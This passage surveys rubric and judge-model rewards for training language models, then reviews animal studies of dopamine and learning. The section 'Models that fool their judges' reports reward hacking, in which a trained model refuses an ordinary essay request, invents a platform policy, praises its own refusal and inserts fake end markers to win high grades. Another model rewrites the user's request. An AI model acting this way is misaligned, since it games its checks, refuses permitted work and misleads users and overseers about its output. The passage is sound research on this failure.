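Here $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and faults have negative weights. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for the likely diagnosis, 3 for saying when to seek emergency care and 2 for plain language, and takes off 4 for inventing a test result. An answer that gives the diagnosis in plain language but invents a test result scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3.

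An answer that only says when to seek emergency care also scores 3 out of 10, so GRPO would reward it and the first answer equally. If the judge overlooks the invented test result in the first answer, that answer scores 7 and GRPO will reward it more. However, graded scores produce fewer ties than pass-or-fail scores, so fewer groups of answers leave the model with nothing to learn from.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such scores to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model turned a reference answer into a rubric. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives the most weight to applying the right formula, which yields 780 units, and to recommending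 only about 150 of them at first, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is dangerous. GPT-4o-mini then judged 16 answers to each question.

The main baseline was a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria. The best rubric method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, instead of adding up the weights by program. It beat the baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. (These are relative gains, so 31% would turn a score of 20 into about 26.)

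A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No criteria and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
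| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the two scores differ by 0.3 points. The exact weights also made little difference. In another comparison, removing the penalties left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised it to 38.8%.

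GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the final HealthBench answers. If that grader tends to accept a vague mention of danger as a proper warning, training can make the model vaguer while still raising its test score. The GPQA result is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key. It shows that training with rubrics can improve performance on tests graded without them, though the gain was modest.

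### Comparing answers and changing the criteria

A judge can reasonably give two stories the same 7 out of 10 even when one is clearly better. Several newer methods therefore have the judge compare pairs of answers, and reward an answer for the comparisons it wins.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compares every pair among eight stories on one criterion, such as whether the plot holds together. A story that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71 for that criterion. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest then carries half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so when four are active, each of the older three counts for one sixth.

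The method relies on the model being better at judging stories than at writing them. Motwani and colleagues checked this before training by having the model choose the best of several of its own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single samples more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

Criteria are added gradually because a model trained on one criterion for too long starts to improve on it at the expense of everything else. In single-criterion runs, the stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model did not improve consistently.

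The next table gives each version's win rate against the untrained model on FictionBench, a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-5.2 grades.

| | Fixed criteria | Criteria added during training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparisons account for most of the gain. The curriculum's extra 4.3 points are less certain, because three runs that added the criteria in random orders finished between 73.9% and 81.0%, a wider spread than the gain. On a second writing benchmark, comparisons with fixed criteria did slightly better than the full method. Comparisons added less on HealthBench, where a fixed rubric improved the score by 8.3%, adding criteria gradually without comparisons improved it by 13.4%, and the full method improved it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge can reliably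 score answers separately when a criterion is fairly factual, such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment.

Three professional annotators also each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The annotators had no part in the reward, so this is good evidence that training improved the fiction. They didn't compare the method with a fixed rubric, so the claim that it beats one still depends on judge models. Those judges weren't always consistent. On another benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the untrained model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

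In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a judge that writes new criteria for every comparison. The judge lists how two answers differ, turns the differences into weighted criteria and scores each one from −2 to +2. If answer A is slightly better (+1) on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse (−2) on one with weight 1, its overall score is (3 × 1 − 1 × 2)/4, or +0.25. The judge follows written principles when choosing criteria. Jia and colleagues refined the general principles by searching for wording that best reproduced people's choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The system's standard of quality therefore still comes from human preferences, but anyone can read and edit the principles. Jia and colleagues report steady gains in training over a conventional reward model.

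Comparing every pair of answers also requires many judgments. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria can require 364 judgments for one prompt. Jia and colleagues reduce this number by comparing every answer with one randomly chosen member of the group.

### Letting a program check what it can

In many tasks, a program can check only part of the answer. For a question about a chart, it can check the number a model gives but not whether the model described the trend fairly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores these two kinds of criteria differently for questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge model scores the other criteria. Failing an essential criterion sets the whole reward to zero, so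 a polished explanation can't make up for a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues compared the rubric method with ordinary RLVR on three sets of training questions, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after RLVR, and 77.7 to 78.2 after training with the rubric method. Rules graded the answers with a fixed form, and GPT-4o-mini graded the open-ended ones, so these gains depend less on a judge's taste than the gains in fiction do. The scores are probably somewhat high for both methods, because Yu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one with the best average on those same benchmarks.

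They also wrote 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and measured how often their scoring system accepted them, with and without its safeguards.

| Kind of answer | Full system | Without the program's check | With the correct value visible to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never commits to a final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
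| Written to fool the system | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers. Showing the system the correct value made it easier to fool, but a developer who tested only ordinary answers would have seen no reason to hide that value. Even the full system accepted 18% of the answers written to fool it, and training would make such answers more common.

Criteria for parts of an answer may also help with credit assignment. In a survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that criteria for individual steps can catch faulty logic behind a correct answer, which an outcome reward can't do.

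### Models that fool their judges

To measure how far a judge's scores can diverge from the quality of the answers, researchers need a second, better grader whose scores aren't used as the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as this grader. They had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Each of these small judges supplied the reward for training another model on general requests, while gpt-oss-120b graded that model's answers.

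Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The next table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the models trained against that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Outside scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Collapsed |
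| 8 billion, learned to reason by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4 billion, first copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, first copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

With the judges that gave a score immediately, most trained models eventually earned the full 9 points from the judge while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b kept falling. With larger judges, the decline started later and from a higher peak, so stopping early would have kept some of the gain. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b itself prevented the decline. A judge's agreement on fixed answers was a poor predictor of how well it worked in training. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a 4-billion-parameter judge with the lowest agreement led to high outside scores.

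Those high scores were another failure, because the model had earned them with a trick. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, the model refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned essays on that subject. All the outputs they read followed this pattern, and gpt-oss-120b gave them high marks. The judging instructions already contained rules against such tricks, and several attempts to stop them with more specific rules failed.

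The same model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades, above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on difficult general requests. A second model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests. This second model had learned to insert false end-of-file markers and to rewrite the user's request so that its own answer fitted best.

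That second model is evidence against the view that comparisons protect against reward hacking. Readers in Motwani and colleagues' experiment confirmed that comparisons can improve fiction, so reward hacking isn't inevitable, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell what prevented it there. Only one of them changed the criteria during training, and they also used different models and tasks.

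The trick's success with GPT-4.1 also shows why a new judge may not provide an independent check. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and they may share weaknesses that another company's model wouldn't have. Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning judges probably helped in part because they had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, including its mistakes. A trick that worked on these judges was therefore likely to work on gpt-oss-120b too.

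### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

A reference answer can provide a reward without a judge. RLPR, a 2025 method, has the model write its reasoning, appends the reference answer, and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward.

Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, and after some reasoning the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6. If it was 0.35 without the reasoning, the reward is the difference, 0.25. Multiplying the three probabilities instead would give only 0.072, so a single unexpected synonym could eliminate the reward for good reasoning. Subtracting the average without reasoning keeps the model from being rewarded for answers it could already predict.

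One substitute reward is the probability a model assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. It removes the need for a program that decides whether two answers mean the same thing, which is hard to write when a correct answer can take many forms. For example, an explanation of why a bridge failed has no fixed wording, but a sound analysis should still make an expert's explanation more likely. The reward is also graded, so attempts that would otherwise all fail can receive different scores.

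Using the probability of a reference answer as the reward still requires having that answer. Reasoning that leads to a different but equally good answer may score poorly, because it can make the reference less likely. This hardly matters for a historical question with one accepted explanation. For a novel, however, it would reward the model for planning a book that somebody has already written, and an unsolved research problem has no reference answer to use. The reward also doesn't measure how the model reached its answer, so reasoning that states the right conclusion early and pads out the rest can score as well as a real derivation.

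### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

When a problem has no reference answer, a program can sample many attempts and treat the most common answer as correct. Other methods reward the model for being confident in its output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds of reward intrinsic because they come from the model's own outputs instead of an outside check.

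Two examples show when rewarding agreement works. On problem A, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% each. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% and another 25%. With enough attempts, the most common answer is right on A and wrong on B. The tilt formula still applies, but it multiplies the odds of the most common answer instead of the correct one. With enough training, accuracy rises to 100% on A and falls to zero on B.

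On a test with one problem of each kind, average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, so the training looks successful. With three problems like B for every one like A, accuracy would fall from 32.5% to 25%. If learning on one problem didn't affect the others, accuracy could therefore rise no higher than the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is already right. A majority vote among the untrained model's attempts would reach that limit without training. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, learning on one affects others, which can raise or lower the limit.

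This explains how rewards for agreement can work well at first, as they did for the Qwen mathematics model, which gained almost as much from its own majority answers as from correct ones. He, Zuo and colleagues also find promising early gains but conclude that a "confidence-correctness ceiling" limits intrinsic rewards as training scales up. Confidence is a useful reward only to the extent that the model tends to be right when it is confident.

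Training can also fail more badly than the ceiling suggests, because a model that answers "0" to every problem earns the full reward for consistent answers without solving anything. He, Zuo and colleagues measure a model's starting knowledge by its Model Collapse Step, which is based on when such training breaks down, and propose it as a practical indicator of how well the model will respond to reinforcement learning. They still find intrinsic rewards useful when a model adapts at the time of use to the small set of problems it has to answer, and training can stop early.

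As an alternative, He, Zuo and colleagues explore using problems that are easier to check than to solve. For example, a program can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. This check needs no answer key and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. They say their evidence that such rewards escape the ceiling is preliminary. Where these rewards work, they again rely on an outside verifier, so they are still restricted to tasks that have an easy check.

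### How much error training can tolerate

All these graders make mistakes, but Plesner and colleagues report that a cheap one is often good enough. They used rubrics to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, choosing from 12 judge models to supply the rewards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the trained models.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, training with Gemma 4 26B, a small open judge, produced scores averaging 1 point below those from the best judge tested and captured 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that mostly picked the cheapest reasonably accurate judge came within 2.7 points of the best judge on average, but on the full medical test it fell 6.2 points short and captured only 46% of the improvement. Plesner and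 colleagues selected Gemma after seeing the results. They also didn't train with any of the three expensive graders, so the cheap judges may fall further behind those.

Judge accuracy mattered at the bottom of the range, where the weakest judge left the 1.7-billion-parameter model well below where it had started. But accuracy alone didn't predict the outcome. Gemma 4 26B and the untrained Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive graders about equally well on hard medical questions. Yet training the 8-billion-parameter model with Gemma as the judge improved it, while training it with Qwen3 8B, a copy of itself, made it worse. Motwani and colleagues' model did improve with a copy of itself as the judge, but that judge compared answers instead of giving each one a separate verdict.

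These results seem to conflict with the fake refusals that fooled much more capable judges. Both can be true, partly because the same grader gives a very different training signal depending on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a grader passes every right attempt and 10% of the wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are right, it passes 10 right ones and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000, so about 9% of the rewarded attempts are right. If half are right, it passes 500 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewarded attempts are right.

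The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern. If they are random, a wrong attempt earns 0.1 on average and a right one earns 1, so training still favours right attempts. If they follow a pattern, the 10% of wrong attempts that the grader accepts might all contain a phrase that it always accepts. Those attempts always earn 1, so training makes them more common as fast as it does the right ones. The table applies the tilt formula to both cases, with β = 0.1.

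| Right attempts before training | Rewarded attempts that are right | Accuracy after ideal training, random errors | Accuracy after ideal training, errors with a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 89.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 98.8% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 99.9% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 90.9% | over 99.9% | 90.9% |

In the last column, the model earns nearly the full reward in every row. Someone who watched only the reward couldn't tell the model that is right 91% of the time from the one that is right 1% of the time.

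Random errors do more harm in practice than the table suggests, because the formula assumes that they average out. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no right attempt. A perfect verifier would give no signal in those groups, but this grader passes at least one wrong attempt in 57% of them, and GRPO then reinforces those wrong attempts. Even so, Plesner and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment on code, in which random error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by only about 1 point.

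Their medical, legal and financial experiments were also in the favourable range. The trained 8-billion-parameter models earned roughly a third to a half of the available credit on medical questions, so the judges had plenty of good material to reward. The runs were also short, at about 100 steps. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the outside scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggests that the model needed that long to learn its trick. That experiment's learning rate was a fifth as high, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. Still, Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for exploitable biases, so graders that worked well in their short runs could still have weaknesses that a longer run would expose.

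### New tasks, or the same problem in the grader

Rubrics are the most promising way to extend reinforcement learning to new kinds of task. They suit work such as clinical advice, where specialists can say what a good answer contains but can't list every good answer. Someone still has to specify the goal, but other people can inspect written criteria. A doctor can object to a rule about bicarbonate doses but can't examine the reasons behind a bare score of 7. The method is most reliable when a program checks as many of the criteria as possible, as in Yu and colleagues' work with images.

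RLPR makes a smaller extension, from answers that a program can match to answers that can take many forms. Whoever wrote the reference answer still decides what counts as correct. Rewarding agreement among a model's answers removes the need for an answer key but adds few tasks, because a program still has to recognize when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers, but 64 attempts at a novel would produce 64 different novels, so there would be no majority answer to reward.

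A judge that gives overall ratings can be applied to almost anything, but its ratings then define what counts as good. A novel is rewarded for matching the judge's taste, and people have to find out separately whether they share it, as Motwani and colleagues did with their annotators. A rubric for a research plan can require a control group and a large enough sample, but the judge still has to decide whether the idea is worth testing. The business strategy is even harder to grade because the judge cannot work out the five years of results by reasoning, so a model trained on its scores would learn to write plans that the judge predicts will make money.

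## Animal experiments on reward and learning

Animals learn from experience without a verifier, rubric or judge model to grade their choices. A rat can learn the route to food in a maze from a handful of rewards, whereas an RLVR run may use millions of attempts. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how animals learn for more than a century, and part of the mathematics of reinforcement learning comes from their experiments.

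### Learning from surprise

In classical conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral cue, such as a light, just before something the animal wants or fears. In trial-and-error conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does, such as whether it presses a bar. Edward Thorndike proposed in an early theory, the law of effect, that animals repeat actions that have satisfying results.

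Pairing a cue with a reward isn't always enough for learning. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat that has learned to expect food after a light. If the experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, still followed by food, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and so the food comes as no surprise. Psychologists call this blocking.

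Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s, measures surprise as a prediction error:

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward received, $V(t)$ is the current estimate of the reward still to come, and $V(t+1)$ is the estimate at the next moment. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adjusts $V(t)$ by a fraction of the error, and this fraction is called the learning rate.

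Suppose a light comes on and juice with a reward value of 1 arrives a moment later. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the learning rate be 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value estimate just before it stays at 0.

On the first trial, the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the estimate for the waiting period to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the light to the waiting period produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and half of that, 0.225, becomes the estimate for the light. The juice is now less surprising and produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the light itself produces an error of 0.9 × 0.225 ≈ 0.20 when it comes on.

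| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error at the start of the wait | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

The prediction error moves from the juice to the light because the animal updates its prediction at each moment using the reward and prediction at the next. This is a method of credit assignment, since the light gains value from juice that comes later. GRPO also subtracts an expected reward, the average across a group of attempts, but it does so once per attempt instead of at every step.

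### The dopamine recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared these errors with recordings from dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that connect to areas involved in motivation and decisions. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice should have arrived. These three patterns match the first row and the last two rows of the table.

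Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food, which also links dopamine to learning from rewards. But this link doesn't show that the neurons signal a prediction error, and the recordings alone can't show that the signal causes the learning. The theory also requires the brain to track how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate adjustable weight for each moment after the light, and conceded that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do the same.

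### Learning backwards from the reward

A different kind of learning could produce the same patterns. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that when a reward arrives, an animal looks back in memory for what came before it. The animal learns how often the cue precedes the reward, and converts this into a forecast using Bayes' rule:

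$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}.$$

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times an hour and 10 rewards arrive, each just after a tone. A tone precedes every reward, but rewards are only a tenth as common as tones, so the backward-looking learner forecasts a 10% chance of reward after each tone. A learner that uses prediction errors would reach the same forecast, but it would revise its estimate after every tone, while the backward-looking learner revises the link between tone and reward only when a reward arrives. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

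Jeong, Taylor and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice in 11 tests for which the two theories made different predictions. In the simplest, mice with no laboratory experience got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should have been the most surprising, so a prediction error would start high and fall slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a tone that had signaled it. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but their dopamine response to the tone continued well after that. This fits the backward-looking theory, in which the link between the tone and sugar can't weaken while no rewards arrive.

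Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the prediction-error account with a different experiment. Mice learned that an odour was followed by water 75% of the time. The researchers then added extra water between presentations of the odour. This water came without warning for one group and after a new odour for another. In both groups, only half of all rewards now followed the original odour, so if mice learned simply by counting what precedes rewards, the link between that odour and water would have weakened equally. But anticipatory licking fell only in the group that got water without warning, and the dopamine response to the original odour fell much more in that group.

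One explanation, based on the formula, is that unannounced water gives a mouse reason to expect a reward at any time, which raises the estimate just before the odour and reduces the error at the cue. If that estimate rose from 0 to 0.5 in the worked example, the error would fall from 0.81 to 0.31. When another odour announces the extra water, a mouse has less reason to expect any between odours.

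This explanation depends on how a mouse divides up the time between rewards, which the experimenters can't observe. A version of the model that assumed perfect timing throughout wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. A theory can fit many results after the fact if modelers have enough freedom to choose how the animal represents time. Qian and colleagues partly answer this concern with neural networks that learned from prediction errors and developed representations similar to the best one the researchers had designed by hand. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) accepts their case. But *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* reports that, in a similar experiment with rats and two kinds of food, a causal model fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model.

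The laboratory that proposed the backward-looking theory has since tested one of its less intuitive predictions, that rewards without a cue can erase what an animal learned about the cue. In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) first taught mice that tones A and B each brought sugar half the time. Tone A then stopped bringing sugar. While it did, one group heard only tone A, and another also heard tone B and still got sugar after it. When tone A began to bring sugar again, the first group relearned it within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine when the sugar arrived after tone B prevented the erasure.

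This result doesn't directly contradict the odour experiment, which measured responses to a cue that still brought rewards. The newer experiment measured how quickly mice relearned a cue after it had stopped bringing rewards.

Neither theory accounts for everything. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, think the original prediction-error account is probably too simple, although two of them also worked on the odour experiment that supports it. Dopamine may also help animals learn how events are connected, even when none of them is a reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats associated cues with the events that followed, including events with no value, but the cues didn't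 gain value of their own.

### Fewer rewards, further apart

Standard prediction-error models don't specify the learning rate, so the 0.5 in the worked example could have been any fraction. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the learning rate depends on the time between rewards. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then got a drop of sugar water. Different groups waited different times for the next tone, and the researchers counted how many pairings of tone and sugar water each mouse had before it began to lick in anticipation of the drop.

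| Wait before the next tone | Pairings needed | Pairings multiplied by the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With waits of 30 seconds to 10 minutes between rewards, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, regardless of the number of rewards. Removing nine out of ten rewards did not change the total time. This rule did not hold for waits of one hour, for which it predicted that the mice would learn after 1.3 pairings.

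Mice with longer waits also got fewer rewards a day, which might have made each reward more exciting or given memories more nights to settle. To test this, Burke and colleagues gave another group only six pairings a day, one minute apart. These mice learned as slowly as the ordinary one-minute group. In a further test, the tone sounded every minute but brought sugar only half the time, which doubled the wait between rewards. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94.

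The backward-looking theory predicts this rule. It updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives, so when rewards are rarer, each must count for more to keep the estimate based on the same span of past experience. Burke and colleagues also fitted a prediction-error model with a learning rate scaled by the time between rewards. It roughly reproduced the behaviour, but they consider the scaling ad hoc because it does not follow from the model's assumptions. Another group of theories, including the one in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, is based on how much a cue changes the expected rate of reward. According to Burke and colleagues, existing theories of this kind explain the effect of longer waits but not the result with half the rewards removed.

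These mice learned a simple connection between a tone and sugar, so the rule may not apply to skills. Burke and colleagues suggest that skills take repetition for other reasons, such as learning to tell similar sounds apart or to control a movement. Still, the experiment shows that the number of rewards can be a poor measure of how much chance an animal has had to learn.

### Learning a maze before the reward

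Animals can also learn a lot before they get any reward. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11. By day 12, the third group was doing as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008) adds that the third group later did better than the first. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it until there was food.

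Macmillan's *Latent Learning* notes that the rats that never got food also improved slightly over 17 days. Something about the maze may have been mildly rewarding, perhaps getting out of it, but that small effect can't explain the third group's sudden improvement.

The experiment closely parallels the dispute about sharpening. Someone who measured only performance would have seen a large gain just after the first reward and might have concluded that the reward taught the rats the route. Similarly, a model's score can jump during RLVR because the reward brings out an ability it already had. The parallel is limited because the rats learned the maze by exploring it, while a language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote.

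Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, measured how many rewards a mouse needs to learn when it can explore freely. After only 10 rewards, mice in a branching labyrinth were making correct 10-bit choices, each as hard as ten two-way choices in a row, which a mouse would get right by guessing once in 1,024 tries. They learned about 1,000 times faster than mice in standard tasks with two options, and many improved abruptly from one minute to the next.

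A mouse in the labyrinth could learn from many more experiences than its ten rewards. It made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, and it could learn from each one where a passage led. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a larger set of maze problems, used computer models to estimate when the mice learned. The models suggest that much of the learning came before the first reward, as the mouse built up a picture of its surroundings. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the regions researchers usually credit with rapid learning, could still solve the mazes. They took longer mainly because they explored less efficiently.

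Maze experiments may make mice look like faster learners than they generally are, because mice are well suited to finding their way through tunnels. The slow learning in two-option tasks is also evidence of how animals learn, and learning an arbitrary rule about which of two buttons brings water may be a fairer comparison with some of the tasks people give to language models.

### Which causes an animal considers

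An animal's natural aptitude also affects which cues it learns to associate with a bad outcome. In Garcia and Koelling (1966), *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, rats drank sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. Some of the rats then got an electric shock, and others became ill from X-rays or a drug. According to Garcia (1981), the shocked rats avoided the "bright, noisy" water but not the sweet water, and the rats that had been ill did the reverse.

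If learning depended only on how strong the punishment was and how noticeable the cue was, the same cue should have worked better in both groups. The reversal shows that rats are predisposed to connect illness with taste, and pain with sights and sounds. Several journals rejected the paper, and Garcia's team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

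Rats can learn to avoid a taste after a single illness, even if the illness begins hours after the taste. In those hours the rat sees, hears and does many things, and a learner that considered them all equally would need many illnesses to find the cause. A built-in bias towards taste makes the cause much easier to find when it is food, but would mislead the rat if the cause were a sound.

### Curiosity, play and imitation

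Mice explore mazes with no food in them, so food can't be the only thing that drives them. Novelty may be rewarding in itself. Schultz and colleagues noted that dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli, though usually only the first few times they appear. Kutlu (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in mice, and that this response fades as the mice get used to them. Raising or lowering the response changed how readily the mice later learned about the same stimulus. These results connect novelty with learning, but they don't show that mice explore to get dopamine.

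Exploring may also have later benefits. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took between 3 and 18 days to learn the best route through a complicated maze, and those that tried more routes at the start learned it sooner. The researchers didn't control how much each mouse explored, so the quicker learners may simply have been more active or less afraid.

Monkeys will work at a problem for its own sake. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive*, Harlow, Harlow and Meyer (1950) gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of pins and latches. The monkeys learned to take it apart without food or any other reward from the experimenters. A verifier that checked only whether the monkeys got food would not have detected this learning.

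Song learning in zebra finches is a clear exception to Sutton's argument that imitation plays little part in how animals learn. A young male memorises an adult's song and practises for weeks until his own resembles it, and males that grow up without hearing a song develop abnormal ones. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, played distorting noise over parts of the finches' songs. Dopamine activity dropped after a distorted syllable and rose when an expected distortion didn't come. The finch therefore seems to use both imitation and reward, taking its target song from an adult and scoring each of its own attempts against it.

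Animals can also learn by watching others what they don't learn by trial and error. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a puzzle box that bees had to open in two steps, with sugar only after the second. No bee solved it alone. The researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step to train a few demonstrators. A third of the untrained bees then paired with a demonstrator learned both steps, without getting a reward for the first. Similarly, a teacher's solutions to 20 problems helped Cai and colleagues' language models start learning from problems they had always failed.

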